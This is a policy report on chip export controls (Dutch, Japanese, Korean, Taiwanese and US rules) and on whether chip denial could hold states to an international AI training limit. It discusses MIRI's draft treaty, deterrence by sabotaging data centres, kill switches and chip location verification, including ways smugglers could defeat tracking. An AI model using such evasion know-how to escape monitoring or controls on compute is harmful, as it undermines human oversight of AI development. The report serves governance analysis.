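- **September 2023:** ASML needed a licence to export its better immersion machines, which use deep-ultraviolet light and a layer of water to print fine patterns.
- **September 2024:** The Netherlands took over licensing of two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States had begun to restrict a year earlier.
- **April 2025:** The government added some equipment for measuring and inspecting chips.

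Japan's rules, which took effect in July 2023, cover 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning silicon wafers, depositing thin films on them and etching patterns. Exporters need individual licences to ship this equipment to most countries outside a group of 42 friendly ones. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules name China as their target, which makes them slightly easier to defend to the Chinese government.

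The rules left Chinese factories with many useful machines. An immersion machine can make finer patterns than it was designed for if the factory exposes the same layer several times, a process called multiple patterning. This is slow and produces more faulty chips, but in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made this way without an extreme-ultraviolet machine. SMIC had bought the necessary equipment before the Dutch rules took effect, and requiring licences for new machines does not affect those already installed.

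Restricting spare parts and repairs could do more. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, new parts and software updates, so a government that stopped these would gradually reduce what Chinese factories could make. The American rules of October 2022 stopped US citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers. ASML and Japanese companies could still send staff who were not American. The Netherlands has required licences for some parts and updates since 2024, but it did not ban all servicing. American toolmakers complain that this leaves the work to their foreign competitors, much as American exporters complained about CoCom.

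Both governments had reason to fear retaliation. Chinese officials reportedly warned Japan in 2024 that further restrictions on servicing would bring severe economic consequences, and Toyota feared losing access to minerals it needed for cars. In 2025, during a dispute with the Netherlands over control of the company Nexperia, China quickly stopped exports of ordinary chips that European carmakers needed. The dispute did not concern ASML's machines, but a Dutch minister considering new controls on them would have to expect a similar response.

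### Chinese purchases of foreign machines

Chinese factories bought much more equipment after the controls began. SEMI, the industry's trade association, counts all sales of chipmaking equipment in China, including purchases by foreign-owned factories and machines from Chinese suppliers. ASML's figures come from its annual reports and include servicing.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
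| Chipmaking equipment sold in China | $28.3 billion | $36.6 billion | $49.6 billion |
| ASML's sales to China | €2.9 billion | €7.3 billion | €10.2 billion |
| China's share of ASML's sales | 14% | 26% | 36% |

In October 2025 the House select committee on China reported that the five largest foreign makers of chipmaking tools had sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Three of the companies are American, one is Dutch and one is Japanese.

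These figures do not prove that the controls failed, because much of the equipment makes older chips for cars and appliances, which the governments had chosen not to restrict. ASML could also deliver old Chinese orders in 2023 because other customers had postponed theirs. But some of the increase was stockpiling. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to the restrictions in January 2023 but did not apply them until July and September, so Chinese buyers had at least six months to order machines. BIS had imposed its own rules within days in 2022 to prevent such stockpiling.

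The increase also made it more expensive for the allies to tighten the controls. In 2022 a complete ban on sales to China would have cost ASML about a seventh of its revenue. By 2024 it would have cost more than a third, at least until other customers bought the machines.

### South Korean memory

South Korea did not join the January 2023 arrangement. Its most important product for AI is high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix and Samsung make by stacking memory chips.

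The United States restricted sales of this memory to China itself in December 2024. The law firm Covington explains that the rule covers stacks above a certain memory bandwidth density:

density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A memory stack needs an export licence if its bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 400 gigabytes a second and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 4, so it is over the limit. BIS set the limit low enough to cover every type of stack then in production. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made in South Korea, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications from Chinese-owned buyers.

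The rule did not cover memory already built into a processor, which BIS judges by the processor's own performance. An H20 could therefore contain fast memory that its Chinese buyer could not buy separately. BIS also gave companies until 31 December to comply with most of the rule, and news of its plans had leaked months earlier. Huawei used the time to build a stockpile that it still partly relied on in 2026.

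South Korea has to consider its companies' factories in China as well as their sales there. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory, which stores files, in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a large share of its ordinary working memory in Wuxi. Both factories need American machines and parts. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would end their standing permission to import these, but it later granted licences for 2026 only. With annual licences, the United States can ask for something in return each year.

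Beijing can put pressure on the same factories. It punished the South Korean retailer Lotte in 2017 for providing land for an American missile-defence system, and Lotte eventually closed its Chinese supermarkets. A memory-chip plant would be a less attractive target because Chinese phone and computer makers use its chips. Still, South Korea is more exposed than the Netherlands, because its companies' factories in China depend on machines that Washington controls and stand on land under Beijing's control.

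### Taiwan's foundries and Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when an American rule cut Huawei off from chips made with US tools. In October 2024 the chip-analysis company TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. TSMC had made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo after noticing that its chip matched the one in the Huawei product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

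CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, uses two dies, so they would be enough for about a million chips, more than Huawei's estimated output of AI chips in 2025. Dies from Taiwan may therefore have supplied much of what looked like China's own production.

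A foundry can detect such a deception more easily than most suppliers because it sees the chip's design. TSMC knew that Sophgo had ordered a very large processor, and its engineers could have asked why an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining equipment, needed so many, but the company had a commercial reason not to ask. TSMC says it obeys the law and told the authorities when it found the problem. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more.

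In response, BIS has presumed since January 2025 that a foundry's most advanced processors need a licence unless a trusted designer or packaging company confirms that they fall below certain limits. One limit is 30 billion transistors, which a packager can estimate without relying on the customer. Smaller chips can still escape the rule, and a packager could defeat it by lying.

Taiwan tightened its controls more slowly, adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted foreign organisations only in June 2025, eight months after the discovery. Taiwanese companies now need government permission to supply either one. Taiwan has strong reasons to cooperate. It depends on the United States for weapons, and Beijing already threatens it militarily, so a trade penalty adds relatively little to the danger. But its government relied on the company to know who TSMC's customers were, as Japan had once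 relied on Toshiba.

### How Washington tries to make allies match its rules

Under the December 2024 rule, as Covington describes it, a foreign-made chipmaking machine can fall under American controls if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses American-designed equipment. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip, and BIS tells sellers to treat a single chip as a warning sign that the controls may apply. Allies can avoid the licence requirement for the most sensitive machines by adopting equivalent controls, and exports from countries that BIS lists are also exempt. The Netherlands and Japan were on the list, but South Korea and Taiwan were not.

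A government that adopts export rules similar to those of the United States can handle its companies' licence applications without US involvement. The United States made neutral countries an offer like this in 1985, but the threat behind the current offer is much stronger. Accepting it also lets allied ministers tell voters that they are defending their country's right to decide. However, even under matching rules, one government may grant licences that another would refuse.

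American suppliers have faced large penalties. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei that were made abroad with controlled equipment, and the design-software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university. In the Applied Materials case, the company sent machines to China through its South Korean subsidiary. The consultancy BRG's *(Don't Be) Too Clever by Half* (2026) concludes that sending goods through an ally does not remove restrictions on the final customer. American authorities brought all these cases, as well as the one against Bosch's German subsidiaries.

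The MATCH Act, now pending in Congress, would also press allies to align their rules with American ones. But in 1987 the State Department argued that punishing allied companies would reduce foreign support for stronger controls, according to papers in the CIA's archive. Japan nevertheless strengthened its law while Congress was threatening Toshiba. The threat seems to have helped, though the department may have been right that carrying it out in full would not have helped.

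### The Cold War and today

CoCom's members agreed that the Soviet army threatened them. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO had decided in the early 1950s to rely on better technology to make its forces more effective, so it had a direct military reason to protect that technology. The controls became stricter when the threat seemed greater. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions, according to the same report. Even so, the members never fully agreed on which civilian goods mattered.

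Allies disagree more about the threat from China. Japan and Taiwan have reason to fear its armed forces, whereas Dutch governments worry more about Russia. In the 1970s some West German officials suspected that without CoCom, Japan would be less careful about exports to Eastern Europe because it did not feel threatened by countries so far away. The Netherlands is just as far from China as Japan is from Eastern Europe. American policy also makes it harder for allies to agree on the danger. A Dutch minister may wonder why ASML should give up sales to protect Western security when the United States has approved the sale of 879,000 advanced AI chips to China.

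The allies also have far more trade to lose now. In the 1980s, trade with the Soviet bloc made up 2 to 6 per cent of the larger European countries' total trade, according to Wrubel. In 2024 China bought almost a fifth of South Korea's exports and a slightly smaller share of Japan's. The Soviet Union also had few ways to retaliate, apart from cancelling orders or, later, withholding gas. China can withhold magnets, minerals and cheap chips that allied factories cannot quickly replace. CoCom's secrecy would have made it harder to single out one member for such retaliation, but governments now publish their rules.

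The main advantage of the present controls is the small number of suppliers. Officials in CoCom countries often argued that the Soviets could buy the same thing elsewhere, and they were right about the pipe embargo. If ten countries make a machine and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing to sell it, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), assuming they decide independently. If only one country makes it, the chance is 90 per cent. Only the Netherlands makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, and the control on them has held since 2019.

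The comparison is less favourable for other equipment. Nikon and Canon in Japan make some older lithography machines, companies in several countries make tools for etching and deposition, and Chinese firms such as Naura and AMEC are replacing some of these tools. An ally that gives up those sales may lose the customer to a Chinese competitor without delaying the customer's factory much. Allied governments are therefore likely to resist American demands most strongly on older tools, where their companies have many sales to lose and China has the most alternatives.

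## Could chip controls hold an unwilling state to an international limit on AI?

Chip controls could probably stop a state with few chips from training the largest AI models if the United States and China both enforced them. The controls could not hold China to a strict limit, because it already has far more chips than it would need to break one. Two proposals from 2025 rely on advanced AI needing large, visible stocks of chips, but they treat a state that refuses very differently. Technology that checks a chip's location would reduce reliance on customs officers in third countries, and the US Congress is close to requiring it or something similar. The United States and China have begun talks on AI but have largely left chip controls out.

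### Why some proposals rely on chips

The thousands of chips needed to train a leading AI model are much easier for a government to find and count than finished models or research ideas. A finished model is a file that anyone can copy, and a research idea can be emailed. The number of arithmetic operations used in training is also a rough guide to what a model can do. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a limit on operations is the nearest practical substitute for a limit on abilities.

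### A treaty with a register of chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted a treaty based on this idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if developers built it with today's methods. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

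| Operations used to train a new model | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the training on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would start at about a third of the computing used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Each member state would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips, but governments would register the chips' location, type and serial numbers and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

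The figure of 16 is based on how long a small cluster would take to reach the limits. Sixteen H100s working at half their top 8-bit speed do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents but are unsure about one with 1,000. They set the ban below the level they consider dangerous partly to leave a margin for error.

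Better training methods would gradually make the register useless. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, training that takes 16 chips now would need less than one chip three years from now (16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6). The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, though its drafters say they would rather have avoided this.

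### What would happen to a state that refused

Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states outside the treaty. They would also need authorisation to sell those states any other chip of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, including the processors in ordinary phones. These controls would be much broader than today's, and could threaten a state without its own chip factories nearly as much as the 1941 oil embargo threatened Japan.

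If a refusing state still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Any member could begin such "Protective Actions" on credible evidence, and the others would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking machines.

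The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but training a model is not an armed attack. Members can agree not to object to a strike, but they cannot give up the rights of a state that never signed. The Security Council could authorise force unless Russia, Britain or France vetoed it.

Scher and colleagues assume that the refusing state is neither the United States nor China, which would lead the coalition. They expect nearly every other country to join, partly because only members could get chips. Third countries would then be members too, with inspectors on their soil. The plan would depend less on their customs officers than today's controls do, but much more on their agreeing to join.

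Denying China chips could not hold it to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations if it refused to comply. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which Epoch AI estimates holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could pass that limit in about three and a half hours. Russia could pass it in little more than a day if the Dell servers that an Indian company reportedly sent there held 9,000 processors as fast as the H100. Those processors would need over four months to reach a limit a hundred times higher, so chip denial is better suited to stopping very large projects than to enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's.

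A secret project in either sponsoring state, the United States or China, would be especially hard to stop because the two would run the treaty through a council that acts by consensus. Either could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own sites. The draft relies instead on each side's intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. For governments that worry about withdrawal from the treaty, the draft also suggests kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters.

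The authors also answer several objections to the plan:

- **It would give governments new powers of surveillance.** They accept this, but think that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.
- **It would be easier to track only new chips.** They reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the total these become.
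- **A country with chips could break out of the treaty quickly.** They considered destroying the chips, which would allow more time to respond, but thought monitoring would preserve more of AI's benefits.
- **No government would sign it.** They agree that the political will does not exist today, but expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the risk.

The last reply assumes that leaders who understood the risk would agree about its size. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and thought superintelligence would win it a war might still refuse a limit.

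### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the rivalry between states and does not require a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state's AI project threatened to give it dominance over the others, they could disable the project, for example with a cyberattack on its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

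In this scheme, export controls serve mainly to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue groups, while the major powers restrain each other by threatening sabotage. The threats work only if the refusing state is vulnerable and knows it, and if its rivals notice its AI project in time. They don't depend on enforcement by third countries, but a data centre in Malaysia that trained a model for a Chinese company could become a target.

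Three RAND analysts objected in March 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear threats deter a state from using weapons, whereas this threat has to stop it from developing a technology, and the state could respond by hiding or protecting its computers. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later replied that deterrence does not require perfect information or exact red lines. That is true of many threats, but a state unsure of its rival's progress may attack a harmless project or wait too long.

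MIRI's draft shares part of this problem, because declared sites are easier to attack as well as to inspect. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a government that distrusted the sponsors could reasonably see the register of sites as a list of targets.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification would let an exporter or a government check where a chip is without asking the host country's customs service. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. No device can produce that signature without the key, and nobody can prepare it in advance. The server measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

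Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to go both ways. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

maximum distance = 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond through fibre, so a response within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not there. Even if the signal travelled by radio at the full speed of light, a chip that responded within 10 milliseconds could be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

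A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply proves little, because an ordinary network fault can make a chip in Johor look as far away as Shenzhen. The time limit must also be shorter for servers closer to China. Bangkok is a little over 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China. For a server in Hanoi, the limit would be about 1.5 milliseconds.

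Replica servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case would fail such a test, because they have no key with which to sign. But the method has several weaknesses:

- **Silence:** A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet. The server then knows that the chip is missing but not where it is, and the host country may still have to let inspectors in.
- **Remote access:** A chip that stays in Johor passes the test even if a company in Shenzhen is renting it.
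- **Stolen keys:** A government that extracted a chip's key could have another device answer from an approved location.
- **Older chips:** Chips already sold would need a software update, which a smuggler has no reason to install.

The queries themselves would be cheap. If an agency ran 200 servers at $50,000 a year each, it would spend $10 million a year, about 5 per cent of BIS's 2025 budget. Most of the money would go to making the chips hard to tamper with and following up on those that did not respond. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that protection against tampering by a capable government working in secret would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be ready in months.

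### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, after a House investigation concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still had to pass that bill, but they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

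The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose periodic inspections instead of signed queries, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that operators could move chips before an expected visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism follows from the text of the committee's version. Inspections at unpredictable times would be harder to evade, but they would need the host government's help.

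The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia argued publicly in 2025 that back doors and kill switches would help hackers. That objection is stronger against a switch that disables a chip than against a query about its location.

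At the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the chips' locations for US government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but software that the operator installs may be easier to defeat than a key inside the chip. The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds.

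Beijing has objected to tracking too. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. The bill covers exports to every foreign country, so H200s that Washington licenses for China would need a tracking mechanism. That would give Chinese officials another reason to steer companies towards Huawei. Beijing's objection also suggests that they might resist a proposal for shared kill switches.

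### When the limit also binds its sponsors

Beijing's main complaint about chip controls is that they hold back China alone. In September 2026 it accused Washington of running a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). A limit that also stopped American companies from training larger models would weaken that complaint. Under Drezner's theory, such a limit should also make agreement easier, because a state gives its rival less of an advantage when both accept the same restriction.

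But a rule that applies equally to every state can still preserve existing advantages. MIRI's draft would let companies keep running the models they had already trained, and the United States has about seven times China's computing power. India and Brazil would have no vote on the council at first, and might conclude that the United States and China were protecting their lead.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, had a similar weakness. It made the United States and Britain scrap some of their warships, but allowed Japan only three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to each of them. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

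A state that rejected an AI treaty would have more reason for resentment than a junior member, because the members would be threatening to attack it over rules it had never accepted. Broad support for the treaty might not change its view, just as a unanimous Security Council vote in 2017 did not change North Korea's.

Third countries would probably be more willing to enforce a shared limit as long as Washington and Beijing both wanted it. In the earlier example, a host country that turned away its Chinese tenants would lose $3 billion a year in income and another $500 million to Chinese retaliation. Turning them away was worthwhile only if keeping them raised the risk of a $20 billion cut-off by more than 17.5 percentage points (3.5 ÷ 20). If China instead did $500 million of damage to the country for keeping tenants who broke the limit, the threshold would fall to 12.5 points (2.5 ÷ 20).

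Smuggling chips to the states still outside the agreement would also become more profitable, because they would have no legal supply. And the two powers might later disagree, as happened when Russia turned against the UN's monitoring of North Korea.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested at the time that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. His proposal left out chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Yet the first dialogue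 took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so the same officials may find it hard to keep AI and chip exports separate.

Within a week the two sides had agreed to a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in November Bessent said the two sides were setting up the warning channel and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. They scheduled another round for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網.

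After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview, he said the United States was curtailing China's remote access to chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement. Inspectors cannot check compliance with an unwritten understanding, although such understandings can still matter.

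Trump has also made conflicting statements about regulation. He said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he had told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The state news agency Xinhua reported in September that China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, whereas MIRI's draft would put two governments in charge.

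Scher and colleagues sketch six stages leading to their treaty and beyond it. The present talks cover parts of the first two, which include joint declarations and secure channels between officials. The two governments would negotiate a training limit only in the third stage, after both had begun to track their chips and tell each other where their data centres were.
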